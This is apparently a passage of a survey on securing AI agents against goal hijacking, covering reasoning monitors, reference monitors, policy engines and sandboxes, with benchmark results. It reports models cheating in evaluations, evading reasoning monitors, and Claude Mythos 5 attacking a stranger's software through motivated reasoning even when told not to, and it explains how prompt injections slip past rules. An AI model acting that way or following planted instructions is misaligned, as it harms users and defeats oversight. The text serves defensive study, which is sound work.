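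A separate estimate, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, used a broader set of tasks and reached a similar figure. It found that the task length at which Astra succeeds half the time without written reasoning is probably 15 to 40 minutes. Using data up to April 2026, the same team had earlier forecast that models would reach 30 minutes only by the end of the decade.

The institute also asked models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones, but still struggled to keep doing so over tens of thousands of words. All of these tests gave explicit instructions, and the report has no figures on how often models leave things out in ordinary use. Some models write as though they have an audience. In one test, Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading it.

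So far, the argument from necessity holds for long and difficult tasks. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can conceal reasoning it needs inside unrelated text, which suggests that Astra can evade a reasoning monitor mainly on tasks that need little written reasoning. But the range of such tasks is growing. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links better silent reasoning to stronger base models and some changes of architecture, and predicts that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. The Stack quotes Tomek Korbak, joint first author of *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, who was at OpenAI when Astra came out, as "deeply worried" by the trend because reasoning monitors have "no good substitute now".

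### Hidden aims and mistaken beliefs

Reasoning can also mislead a monitor without concealing anything, when the agent honestly writes down a wrong conclusion. An investigator who reads "this account belongs to the test" may not be able to tell whether the agent believes it. When UK AISI asked models about their attempts to cheat in its tests, the models described the cheating as wrong less than half the time. They often said it was allowed, perhaps because they had misunderstood the rules.

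The clearest example comes from Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, which tried to plant malicious code in a stranger's software project during one of the institute's tests. It wrote that the project's maintainer was a simulated character. Järviniemi and colleagues found that its reasons for this claim were often invalid. For instance, Mythos 5 inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but a human programmer who uses an assistant would have the same file.

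Agents on long tasks periodically replace their history with a summary. The researchers then edited this summary to indicate that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. After about four edits, Mythos 5 would usually answer, when asked directly, that an attack would do real harm and was outside its task. But when it resumed the task, it attacked in every observed run, even after 16 edits. When the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 runs. Five of the six other models compared also often attacked in situations where the models had said that an attack would hurt real people.

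The researchers describe this pattern as motivated reasoning, meaning reasoning that reaches whatever conclusion lets the task continue. Simple confusion does not explain it well, because a confused model should sometimes make mistakes in the other direction, yet every clearly invalid argument they found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Motivated reasoning doesn't require a secret plan, and a monitor may accept it because it makes the action seem reasonable. Anthropic judged that, for this reason, its own monitor, which reviews records afterwards, would probably not have flagged the model's behaviour in a similar incident.

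Mythos 5 judged the situation better when asked directly than while working. This is a reason to have a monitor assess the evidence independently, rather than only checking whether the agent's explanation makes sense.

### What Ana's assistant would write

In goal hijacking, mistaken belief is usually a bigger problem than concealment, because a deceived assistant has no reason to hide its reasoning. How much a monitor can learn from that reasoning depends on what the planted text says and how much the assistant writes about it.

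If the line tells the assistant to send the file to a stranger, the assistant may write that the notes contain this instruction. A monitor that looks only for bad intent could miss this. A monitor that can see Ana's request and looks for instructions from anyone else should flag it, but must still allow Bob's request for the spreadsheet.

The line in the notes might instead claim that Bob has changed his address. The assistant would then write that it is sending the budget spreadsheet to Bob's new address. Its reasoning would be complete, easy to read and sincere, so better training against hidden reasoning would not stop the file from going to the stranger. The assistant might at least mention that the address came from the notes, which would give the monitor something to check.

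The assistant might also write only that it will now send the file to Bob. Copying an address requires no reasoning, so the monitor depends on the assistant's habit of explaining itself. Greater control over reasoning could make this worse, since an attacker who can steer an agent's actions may also be able to influence its explanations. Like a filter on the notes, the monitor needs an outside record, such as Ana's address book, to tell whether the address is Bob's, whatever the assistant writes.

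## Why does systems security check what a program does?

An ordinary program doesn't explain its actions, so a monitor has no reasoning to read. People who protect shared computers have spent decades checking what programs try to do, such as open a particular file or send data to a particular destination. Designers of AI agents now borrow these checks. Security research also shows that there are some questions about a program that no check of this kind can answer.

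### The reference monitor

In the early 1970s, the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Existing defences kept outsiders away from the machine, but *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) addressed the threat from a malicious user who has a legitimate account and can run any program. A hijacked agent is a similar threat because it already has its user's access.

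Anderson proposed the reference monitor, which checks every attempt to use a file, device or program against a list of what the user behind the attempt may do. The list works like a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each file or device, and permissions such as "read" or "write" in the cells. If the cell for Ana's assistant and the payroll file is empty, the assistant can't open that file, whatever its reason for trying.

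The monitor has to resist tampering, check every access, and be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Anderson showed how GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the time, failed to meet these requirements. The hardware confined each user's program to its own part of memory, but most of the operating system ran with that check switched off, even when it was working on a user's behalf. Treating the whole operating system as the monitor didn't help, because nobody could fully verify its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions.

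The demand for a small monitor came partly from distrust of testing by attack. Anderson pointed out that friendly attackers can reveal flaws, but if they fail, the system's security is unknown. The same caution applies to the 129 browser scenarios in which no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5. A programmer can read a few lines of code that compare an address with a list and confirm that they work for every address, but nobody can yet do this for a language model. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) notes that if a probabilistic monitor correctly refuses access 99% of the time, an attacker can look for the other 1%.

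### Least privilege and complete mediation

Two principles from the 1970s generalize these ideas. Least privilege means giving a program only the permissions its task requires. Complete mediation means checking every access to a protected resource, as the reference monitor does. Security engineers also prefer to list what a program may do and refuse everything else. A mistake in that list usually blocks something legitimate and someone complains, whereas a mistake in a list of forbidden actions lets something through, perhaps unnoticed.

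*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) examines eleven real attacks on agents and chatbots. At least six involved more privilege than the task needed, and all eleven involved information going where it should not have. Least privilege would have limited the damage in some of these cases even if nobody had recognised the attack. But it can't remove permissions that the task needs, and Ana's assistant needs to read files and send email.

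### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes how a program did harm with permissions it needed. Customers of Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers, used a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run. The compiler had permission to write to its own system directory because it recorded statistics in a file there. It also let customers name a file to receive debugging output, and one customer named Tymshare's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system checked that the compiler had permission to write to that directory and let it overwrite the billing records.

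Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy. It was acting with two sets of permissions, its own and the customer's, and had no way to specify which set to use for a particular file. The customer had not broken into anything, and the operating system had not skipped a check.

Ana's assistant is in much the same position. It has Ana's permission to send email, and the planted line supplies a stranger's address, just as the customer supplied the name of the billing file. The mail server receives a valid request from Ana's account. If anything, the assistant's position is worse, because the compiler was supposed to accept file names from customers, whereas whoever planted the line had no right to give the assistant instructions.

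Hardy's solution was the capability, an unforgeable token that identifies a thing and grants permission to use it. The compiler would have its own token for the statistics file, and a customer who wanted debugging output would have to supply a token for the output file. A customer without a token for the billing file could not direct the compiler to write to it, even if they knew its name.

Ana could similarly give her assistant a token for sending email to Bob. The planted line could then supply the stranger's address but not the token needed to email it. Protecting the choice of file is harder, because the assistant has to read the notes to learn which one Bob wants. If Ana hands over tokens for all her files, a planted line could still get the assistant to send Bob the payroll. In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, Rajani, Garg and Rezk later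 formally defined freedom from such attacks and related it to information-flow integrity, which broadly means keeping untrusted data from influencing things that should depend only on trusted data.

### What a monitor can enforce from a single run

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) identifies a limit on reference monitors that observe the steps of one run as they happen and stop the program when it is about to break a rule. These monitors have no access to future steps, or to what the program would have done in other circumstances. The paper shows that they can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that some bad thing must never happen.

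More precisely, let G be the set of runs that a rule allows. G is a safety property if every run σ outside it satisfies

there is a step i such that, for every continuation τ, the run σ[..i]τ is also outside G

where σ[..i] means the first i steps of σ. In other words, every violating run has a finite beginning that no later behaviour can repair. The monitor can stop the program at that point without worrying that it has interrupted a run that would have turned out to be acceptable.

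A monitor can enforce the rule "no email after reading a secret file", which is adapted from one of Schneider's examples. The monitor only has to remember whether the assistant has read a secret file yet.

| Step | What the assistant asks to do | What the monitor remembers | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the calendar | No secret read | Allow |
| 2 | Email Bob | No secret read | Allow |
| 3 | Read the salary file | Secret read | Allow |
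| 4 | Read the meeting notes | Secret read | Allow |
| 5 | Email Bob | Secret read | Block |

If the email at step 5 went out, nothing the assistant did afterwards could make the run comply. By contrast, "answer every customer eventually" is not a safety property, because the assistant might still answer at the next step, however long a customer has waited. Adding a deadline of 20 steps makes it a safety property. A deadline of ten seconds does too, but a monitor can't enforce it, because time keeps passing after the monitor stops the program.

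Safety properties are easy to combine. An agent that runs under several monitors must satisfy all their rules. An operator can also replace a rule with a stricter one and the original will still hold, though the stricter rule may block useful work. In the extreme case, a monitor that blocks every action enforces every safety rule that an idle program would satisfy.

The rule also depends on how well its terms are defined. Schneider warned that a program may have many ways to send a message, some obscure, and that the definition of "email" or "send" has to cover them all. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes how Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, required human approval for many commands that could send data to unknown addresses, but mistakenly exempted one.

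### Why a log can't show that a secret stayed out

The email rule is cruder than most people want. It would stop Ana's assistant from emailing Bob about lunch after reading the salary file. A better rule might be that the secret must not influence the message, which computer scientists call noninterference. SRI, a research institute where the theory was developed, says that one part of a system does not interfere with another if nothing the first does can influence what the other later sees.

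Suppose a secret file records whether Ana's company is planning layoffs. Two programs each read the file and then email an outsider to arrange a meeting.

| | Layoffs planned | No layoffs planned |
|---|---|---|
| Program A writes | "Let's meet at ten" | "Let's meet at ten" |
| Program B writes | "Let's meet at ten" | "Let's meet at eleven" |

Program A reveals nothing about the layoffs, while Program B reveals whether they are planned to anyone who knows how it works. But if layoffs are planned, both programs read the file and send the same email, so their logs are identical. A monitor that sees only the log must give both programs the same verdict, and it will be wrong about one of them. Telling them apart requires comparing what each program does when layoffs are planned with what it does when they aren't.

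Schneider's argument generalises this. If a rule judges each run separately, removing some runs from an acceptable set always leaves an acceptable set. A program that might suggest either time, whether or not layoffs are planned, has four possible runs, and its emails reveal nothing. If the two runs that Program B never produces are removed, the emails in the remaining runs always reveal whether layoffs are planned. Noninterference therefore can't be a safety property, and no monitor that watches single runs can enforce exactly that rule.

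Whether an agent has been hijacked is a question of the same form. Ana's assistant was hijacked if it would not have sent the file to this address without the planted line in the notes. Guan and colleagues measure influence in this way by comparing runs with and without a hint, but that takes dozens of runs, and a monitor deciding whether to release one email has only one run to examine. In practice, monitors enforce a stricter rule, such as "no email after reading a secret file", which rules out the unwanted influence along with some harmless behaviour. Designs that track where each piece of data came from can make the rule more precise.

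### Learning what normal calls look like

Someone has to write all these rules. In *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996) tried to learn them from a program's normal behaviour instead. They recorded the system calls of sendmail, a Unix mail program. System calls are requests to the operating system, such as "open" and "read". For each call, they listed which calls followed it within a short window, and at what distance. In a new recording, they counted the pairs of calls that were not on the list in that order and at that distance. In one worked example, changing one call in a sequence of eight produced 4 mismatches out of a possible 18, or 22%.

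Sendmail's behavior was very regular. The researchers sent it 112 varied test messages, which produced more than 1.5 million system calls, but the database had only about 1,500 entries. They then compared the database with recordings of other programs, attacks and an accidental fault, with these results for a window of six calls.

| Recording compared with normal sendmail | Mismatches |
|---|---|
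| Seven other programs, ten recordings | About 5% to 32% |
| Break-in using a special command-line option | 4.1% |
| Break-in through the error log, four recordings | 1.5% to 4.2% |
| Break-in through an old mail alias | 0.3% |
| Two failed break-ins | 0.4% and 1.7% |
| Mail forwarded in a circle by mistake | 1.8% |

The method detected every attack in the table without having seen any of them before. But the accidental mail loop looked more abnormal than one of the successful break-ins and about as abnormal as the least abnormal recording of another. An operator who set the threshold low enough to detect every attack would also get an alarm for the loop.

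Forrest and colleagues expected their method to miss attacks in which the program makes its normal calls, and intruders who use someone else's account. Other researchers later criticised the method for its false alarms and found that attackers could make harmful activity resemble normal activity. A hijacked assistant's activity already looks partly normal, since it works from its user's account and sending email is part of its job. The method also ignored each call's arguments, and for Ana's assistant one argument, the recipient's address, is the only difference between the right email and the leak.

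### What changes when the program is an agent

Sendmail's calls were regular because it ran the same code for every message. Ana's assistant may summarise a meeting in the morning and book a train in the afternoon, so an unusual series of calls may only mean that she asked for something new.

Written rules have a similar problem. An Android developer builds an app for a fixed purpose and can state in advance which permissions it needs, but an agent's purpose depends on what its user types. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who tells a browser agent to "comment on GitLab issue 745 that we're done" (GitLab is a site where programmers track their work). Least privilege would require a rule that lets the agent open that issue and write in its comment box but do nothing else on the site, and nobody could have written that rule before the user made the request.

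If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the permissions have to change. The agent has already read the issue page, which strangers may have edited, so text on the page could mislead a model that sets the new permissions from the agent's full context. Clearing the context first is safer, but the agent loses what it has learned. The page might also say that issue 745 depends on another issue. A good summary would cover both, so the agent should then act on something it found in untrusted content. Browsers face a comparable problem when a web page loads extra code, but they can usually identify the address the code came from and restrict it accordingly. An agent has no equally reliable record of where an instruction in its context came from.

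Some agents also act in ways that are hard to write useful rules for. A browser agent may work through clicks and keystrokes, and a rule about clicking on a certain part of the screen stops making sense when the page changes. Christodorescu and colleagues point to ceLLMate, a system that instead checks the messages the browser sends to websites, which differ depending on whether the agent is posting a comment or reading one.

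*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues for treating the model as an untrusted component and placing a reference monitor between it and everything it can affect. The case for this is strong, because a blocked call does no harm whether it came from a planted instruction, a mistake or an aim of the model's own. The monitor doesn't need to determine which of these caused the call, whereas a reader of the agent's reasoning often does.

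Checking what a program does requires a rule that matches what the user meant. The paper proposes using formal verification, mathematical proof about software, to check rules that a program derives from a user's request, though it describes this as an open research problem. Suppose Ana's address book lists a work address and a private one for Bob. Code could enforce "send only to Bob's work address" or "send to either" without error, but her request, "send Bob the file he asked for", doesn't specify which rule she would want.

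## How can written rules decide which tool calls run?

A policy engine applies the idea of a reference monitor to an agent's tool calls. It is ordinary code that sits between the model and its tools and checks each call against a policy, a list of rules about which calls may run and with which arguments. Writing a policy that fits requests like Ana's is much harder than checking calls against it.

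### What happens to a tool call

The engine handles each call in four steps.

1. It intercepts the call before the tool runs.
2. It reads the tool's name and arguments, such as the recipient and attachment of an email.
3. It tests the conditions in the rules for that tool. A condition can concern the arguments ("the recipient is on this list") or the session so far ("the user has confirmed this booking").
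4. It allows the call, denies it or asks a person to decide.

Two rules may match the same call, so the engine needs an order of precedence. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) puts rules that forbid a call ahead of rules that allow it, and blocks any call that matches no rule. The agent can continue the task after a blocked call. By default, Progent returns an error message that gives the reason, repeats the user's request and suggests trying other tools or arguments.

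Rules that depend on what has happened in the session need reliable facts. If planted text claims that Ana has approved a payment, the agent may repeat the claim as though it were true. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) therefore takes such facts only from the fields of tool results and the user's own messages, and ignores what the agent writes. It also requires a new confirmation for each attempt, so an agent whose booking fails must ask again before retrying.

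A policy for Ana's request might look like this. Whoever writes it needs only the request, her address book and the names of her folders.

| Rule | Tool | Condition | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Send email | The attachment is from the Payroll folder | Deny |
| 2 | Send email | To Bob's work address, first email of this task | Allow |
| 3 | Send email | To Bob's work address, any later email | Ask Ana |
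| 4 | Read file | The file is outside the Payroll folder | Allow |
| 5 | Any other call | None | Deny |

The engine uses the first rule that matches. Suppose the assistant reads the notes and asks to send the budget spreadsheet to Bob's work address. Rule 1 doesn't match, because the spreadsheet is in another folder. Rule 2 does, so the email goes out. If the planted line instead leads the assistant to address the same email to the stranger, none of the first four rules match and rule 5 blocks the call, but the assistant can still send Bob his file afterwards.

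### Rules that developers write

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small language for rules of this kind. Each rule names an event that triggers it, the conditions to check and a response. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to send $100 to Bob, the user's son. Before any transfer, a rule checks whether the recipient is a family member and, if not, asks the user to confirm. This would catch a transfer to a colleague also called Bob.

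The researchers tested AgentSpec on risky instructions from the user rather than on prompt injection. Across 25 kinds of risky code, the rules stopped more than 90% of unsafe runs. With an agent that controls a robot arm, they stopped every hazardous task, while the share of safe tasks the agent completed fell from 58.62% to 54.26%. Checking the conditions took 1 to 3 milliseconds, in runs that lasted 10 to 25 seconds on average. But the researchers had written the rules from descriptions of the same risks, so the results show that the engine enforces rules quickly and consistently, not that developers will think of the right ones.

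Hand-written rules have also worked against injections. On Agent Security Bench (ASB), which covers ten kinds of agent, attacks succeeded 70.3% of the time without a defence and never succeeded against rules that Shi and colleagues wrote by hand. When a model wrote the rules, 3.9% of attacks succeeded. Most of the attacks that still succeeded used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. The researchers doubt that a person could tell these tools apart without knowing in advance which ones to trust.

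Fixed rules work less well when one assistant does many different jobs. In *Contextual Agent Security*, Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025) gave an assistant 20 office tasks, such as backing up important files by email. With no policy, it completed an average of 14.0. It completed none under a fixed policy that barred every change, and 12.2 under one that barred only deletion. The second policy did not stop the assistant from forwarding messages about security flaws when an email told it to. Whether forwarding them was wrong depended on what the user had asked for, which a fixed policy doesn't take into account.

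### Rules that a model derives from the request

Tsai and Bagdasarian at Google built Conseca, a prototype in which a language model writes a new policy for each request. The model receives the request and context the developer has chosen to trust, such as email addresses and folder names. It doesn't receive the contents of emails or files, so instructions planted there can't influence the policy. Ordinary code then enforces the policy while the agent works.

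For each tool, the model writes whether the agent may use it, what the arguments must look like, and a reason that a person can check. In one example, Alice asks the assistant to answer any urgent work emails. The resulting policy lets the assistant send email only from Alice, only to addresses at work.com, and only with "urgent" in the subject. It forbids deleting email because the task doesn't require that.

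With Conseca, the assistant completed 12.0 of the 20 tasks, about as many as with the permissive fixed policy. It refused to forward the security messages in every task except one, in which the user had asked it to carry out the tasks in urgent emails. The study planted only one email, so it gives no attack success rate. Writing a policy can take seconds, depending on the size of the model, but happens only once per task.

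A model can write a bad rule even when nobody is attacking it. The sample policy for Alice requires "@work.com" to appear somewhere in the recipient's address, not necessarily at the end, which is looser than the stated reason. Tsai and Bagdasarian suggest replacing such text patterns with simpler conditions, such as a required ending. Wang, Poskitt and Sun measured these errors for the robot agent. Rules written by OpenAI's o1 were correct for 95.56% of the actions they flagged, but caught only 70.96% of all risky actions. Given a vague instruction to avoid unsafe pouring, o1 banned all pouring, even to water a plant. Another of its rules did not flag heating a kettle full of wine, which is unsafe.

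The other weakness is that some requests don't contain enough information to write a tight policy. Tsai and Bagdasarian give the example of a user who asks the assistant to do whatever a manager's email requests. A model that can't see the email can't determine which tools the task needs. It could ask the user, or the system could clean up the email and show it to the model, though a cleaned email may still contain a false claim. Ana's request partly has this problem, because it names Bob but not the file.

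### Changing the rules during a task

Progent also has a model write the first policy from the user's request, but lets the model propose changes as the agent learns more. In one example from Shi and colleagues, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that arrived by email. The agent finds out only after opening the email that it must summarise recent messages and post the summary to Slack, so the policy has to expand. But one of the messages it then reads contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger, and following that instruction would also require expanding the policy.

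Progent handles this by treating changes that add permissions differently from those that only remove them. Let A(P) be the set of calls that policy P allows. A new policy P′ is a narrowing if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

which means that P′ allows nothing that P did not. There may be infinitely many possible calls, so Progent can't compare the two policies call by call. It uses an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together. For each tool, the solver looks for arguments that P′ would allow and P would not. If there are none, the change takes effect automatically. Otherwise it is an expansion, and needs approval.

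Suppose Ana's first policy allowed both of Bob's addresses. Removing his private address would narrow the policy. If the planted line led the model to add the stranger's address, the solver would detect an expansion, however convincing the line was. Ana, who may know whether Bob has really changed his address, could then refuse the addition.

Shi and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as both the agent and the writer of the rules. The first policy alone reduced attack success from 39.9% to 2.5%. With policy changes allowed and every expansion approved automatically, it fell to 1.0%. When a person reviewed the first policy and each expansion, no attack succeeded, but the test assumed a careful reviewer who would reject an attacker's address. Only 6% of changes needed approval. According to Yu and colleagues, an earlier version of the Progent paper reported that utility fell from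 79.4% to 76.3% with model-written rules. Checking a call is fast because it involves no model, but writing and revising the policy requires extra model calls while the user waits.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) argues that hand-written rules are prone to error, and that a model revising them after reading hostile text may loosen them. The solver helps with the second problem only if somebody reviews the expansions it detects. If expansions are approved automatically, Progent relies on the model that writes the rules to resist the same text that misled the agent. Shi and colleagues found that attacks aimed at this step raised the attack success rate only slightly, so the model resisted most of them, but this experimental result does not guarantee that it will resist others.

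### Rules compiled from an organisation's policy

Many organisations already have written rules for their staff. An airline's policy may state when an agent can cancel a booking, whoever is asking. Translating such a policy into code avoids writing a new one for every request, though the translation can contain errors.

Winston, Winston and Just (2026), in *Solver-Aided Verification of Policy Compliance in Tool-Augmented LLM Agents*, translated a 1,242-word airline policy into logic. It came from τ²-bench, a successor to the customer-service benchmark τ-bench. A language model's first attempts contained syntax errors. When the researchers fed the errors back to it, the code ran but left out many of the rules. A commercial tool from Amazon produced about 600 lines and, according to a language-model judge, covered about 95% of the policy. But it had translated one rule as

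booked within 24 hours ⇒ cancellation allowed

This permits cancellation within 24 hours but doesn't forbid it later. For a booking made last week, the left side is false, so the rule has no effect and the solver can still treat the cancellation as allowed. People reading the original policy understand it to mean "only within 24 hours", even though the word "only" isn't there. The researchers had to find and repair gaps like this by hand.

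In this system, a model extracts the relevant facts from the conversation before each call, and the solver checks whether the call is compatible with the rules. Among calls that changed data, the solver reduced the share that were invalid from about half to 29%, although the agent also made fewer correct calls. Overall task success rose slightly. The test covered ordinary mistakes rather than hijacking, and an attacker might be able to mislead the model that extracts the facts.

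Formal methods can check more than one call at a time. *Soteria* (2026) describes a system that verifies an entire plan before any of it runs, including whether the agent could get stuck halfway. These methods take work to set up. *LEANGUARD* (2026) reports 45 rules for three customer-service policies with a total of 43 tools, written in 583 lines of Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The rules cover only the parts of each policy that a check on tool calls can enforce.

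NOMOS is a simpler attempt to do this. A person first prepares a fixed list of conditions, such as "the user has confirmed". A language model then matches each sentence of the policy to conditions and tools in five separate runs, and the compiler keeps the rules that appear in a majority of them. Before that selection, ordinary code checks whether each proposed rule could work. For example, the retail policy required the agent to identify the customer before doing anything else. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool, including the two that identify customers, until the customer had been identified. Enforcing that rule would have made every conversation fail.

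Defects of this kind affected 37% of the proposed airline rules and 13% of the retail ones. When Yu and colleagues switched off all the checks in a separate test, 8 of the 14 airline rules and 3 of the 5 retail rules could not function. Some rules fail silently instead. In AgentDojo's travel and workspace suites, one compiled rule checked an argument called `recipient`, but the email tool's argument was called `recipients`, so the rule never blocked an email.

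These checks don't show whether a working rule matches the policy. One telecom rule required making sure that a bill was overdue before requesting payment, but the compiler turned it into a ban on requesting payment for overdue bills. Yu and colleagues found the error by running the rules on old conversations in which an agent without the rules had succeeded. The ban would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in those conversations.

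With the repaired rules, the share of data-changing calls that broke policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% for airline tasks and from 30.8% to 6.9% for retail tasks. Yu and colleagues measured these rates with a separate set of hand-written rules. The airline starting rate is 36.8% if the policy is read to let a single "yes" from the customer cover several changes announced together. The share of airline tasks that the agent solved in all three attempts rose from 23.0% to 37.0%. Each decision took about 3 microseconds.

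They then tested NOMOS against injections in all four AgentDojo workplaces, using the open model Gemma 4 as the agent. Utility here is measured on runs without an attack.

| Workplace | Attack success without rules | With rules | Utility without rules | With rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 46.5% | 0.0% | 79.2% | 70.8% |
| Slack | 70.5% | 0.0% | 90.5% | 14.3% |
| Travel | 10.0% | 3.6% | 75.0% | 70.0% |
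| Workspace | 7.3% | 0.0% | 87.5% | 65.0% |

AgentDojo has no written policies, so the researchers wrote one for each workplace, knowing what the attacks were. That makes these results less convincing than the airline ones, where the policy came with the benchmark.

On the Slack tasks, the agent completed 19 of 21 without the rules and three with them. The rules let the agent write only to people, channels and web addresses that the user has named. Ordinary Slack tasks often involve a link or channel that the agent finds in a message, and the rules can't distinguish these from an attacker's. Labels recording where data came from would allow finer rules, but somebody would still have to decide which sources may supply an address.

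Yu and colleagues also ran Progent on the banking tasks with the same model. Attack success fell to 5.6%, and utility without an attack fell to 62.5%. Of the 16 attacks that succeeded, 12 came from two tasks in which the user asked to have a bill paid but didn't give the account number, so a policy based on the request had none to enforce. NOMOS blocked payments to the attacker in those tasks because its rule allowed only payees whom the user had named or paid before. In one of the two tasks, that rule also blocked payment of the real bill, whose account number appeared only in the file. With 16 banking tasks, the difference in utility between the systems could be chance, but where the rules come from would matter for any request that leaves out the recipient.

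### Permitted calls that do harm

A rule can correctly allow a call that turns out to be harmful. In 8 of the 288 banking attacks on the agent protected by NOMOS, the planted text asked for a payment that would reveal a dinner companion's account number to the attacker. The agent misunderstood and, in nearly every case, paid the companion. AgentDojo recorded these attacks as failures because the attacker got nothing, but the user still lost money to a payment nobody had legitimately requested. NOMOS allowed the payment because the account's history included the payee. With Llama 3.3 as the agent, 11 of 140 attacks diverted money this way, for a total of $41,250.

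Yu and colleagues say that preventing this would require a rule linking each payment to a specific request, but they have not tested one. They also warn that a list of past payees is only as trustworthy as the process that adds to it, and suggest asking the user to confirm payees found that way. In another case, the Llama agent emailed a user's passport and card numbers to an address the user had named. The recipient was legitimate, so only a rule about the message's content could have blocked the email.

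Shi and colleagues do not intend Progent to prevent harm that an agent can do with only the permissions its task needs. They left out two AgentDojo attacks that steer the agent towards a different hotel, arguing that an attacker who controls the hotel listings could falsify them and mislead a person too. They also exclude attacks that only change what the agent tells its user. To address these gaps, they propose combining Progent with other defences. Adding Progent to the Meta-SecAlign model, which already ignores most planted instructions, reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 4.8% to 0.3%.

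Code can check a recipient's address more easily than it can interpret a shell command or a click on a screen. Even with Ana's email, though, the rules can let the wrong file through. If the attacker writes in the planted line that Bob wants the payroll, rule 1 blocks the email. If the attacker writes that Bob wants a confidential contract from another folder, rule 2 allows it, because the recipient is Bob and this is the first email. Ana could add the contract to the forbidden files, but only if she thought of it beforehand. The engine could instead show her the file and the recipient and require her approval before sending anything. That would work for one email, but Tsai and Bagdasarian warn that people who have to confirm too many actions tire of it and grant more permission than they should.

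## What does a sandbox protect once an agent is hijacked?

A tool call that only names a script to run gives a policy engine little to check. A sandbox applies its limits while the script runs. Programs must go through the operating system to open a file or contact a server, so the operating system can block these actions whether the agent ran the script for its user or for an attacker.

A sandbox can limit which files an agent reads or changes, which network addresses it contacts, and which other programs it can start or interfere with. These limits have to cover every program that the agent's commands start, or a script could escape them by launching another program. Credentials, the passwords and tokens that give access to other systems, need separate limits because a sandbox on Ana's laptop can't control what a mail server lets someone with her password do.

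### Codex and Claude Code

*Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company's staff use Codex, its coding agent. Administrators permit two modes, and employees can't override that choice. Codex can't change files in read-only mode, but in workspace-write mode it can change those in listed folders, such as the one where a developer keeps projects.

Codex's network traffic passes through a proxy, a program that checks each destination. The sample settings allow OpenAI's own domains and a Microsoft login page, and block pastebin.com, where anyone can publish text. Unfamiliar domains need approval. Web searches use OpenAI's stored copies of pages, so the agent doesn't contact the outside site, but a stored page can still contain planted instructions. Codex keeps its login credentials in the operating system's secure keyring.

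This boundary has exceptions. Codex can ask to do something outside the sandbox, and a second model can approve low-risk requests without interrupting the user. A few commands run outside the sandbox without approval, including one that displays proposed code changes on GitHub. That command doesn't modify anything, but on a public project it can return text written by strangers.

Anthropic added a similar sandbox to its coding agent, Claude Code, in October 2025, using isolation features of Linux and macOS. By default, shell commands can change files only in the folder where the user started the agent, though they can read most of the computer. A proxy prompts the user before a command contacts a new domain. Anthropic argued that both limits are necessary, because an agent with open network access can send out any file it can read, and an agent that can change any file may be able to remove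 its network limits. Anthropic also reported that its staff saw 84% fewer permission prompts, because commands within the limits could run without approval.

### The limits applied to Ana's request

Suppose Ana's assistant runs under limits like these, with the notes and the budget spreadsheet in its working folder. Her company has added its mail server to the list of allowed destinations. The assistant opens the notes and follows the instruction planted in them.

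| What the planted line asks for | What happens |
|---|---|
| Change a file outside the working folder | Both products block it unless someone approves an exception |
| Upload the spreadsheet to an unfamiliar website | Both ask for approval first |
| Delete the spreadsheet | Codex blocks it in read-only mode, but its workspace-write mode and Claude Code's sandbox allow it |
| Email the spreadsheet to the stranger | Both allow it |

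The email gets through because the proxy checks only which server the assistant contacts. Messages to Bob and to the stranger go to the same mail server, and the recipient's address is inside the message. If the assistant sends email through a connector that runs outside the sandbox, the sandbox doesn't restrict the email at all.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) points out that uploading code can be routine or a leak, depending on whether the destination is private or public. Private and public projects can be on the same website, so a rule about domains can't separate them.

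A narrower credential would help Ana more. Her company could give the assistant a mail account that can send only to colleagues. The mail server would then reject any message to the stranger's address, whichever program sent it. Like the written rules, though, the restricted account wouldn't stop the wrong file from going to Bob.

### Which power can the task do without?

In June 2025 the programmer Simon Willison described a "lethal trifecta" of capabilities: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. An agent with all three can follow a stranger's instruction to collect private data and send it to them. Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of theft, even if the agent is completely fooled.

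Meta's "Rule of Two", published that October, widens the last power to cover changes such as deletions and payments, as well as leaks. Under the rule, an agent working without supervision should have at most two of the three powers in a session. If a task needs all three, a person or another reliable check should approve the agent's actions.

The right power to remove depends on the job.

| Task | Untrusted content | Private data | Sending or changing things | What the operator can remove |
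|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise the meeting notes for Ana | Needed | Needed | Not needed | Email and network access |
| Reserve a hotel room, paying on arrival | Needed | Not needed | Needed | Access to Ana's files and inbox |
| Send employees their payslips | Not needed | Needed | Needed | Web pages, incoming mail and any file an outsider can edit |
| Send Bob the file he asked for | Needed | Needed | Needed | Nothing |

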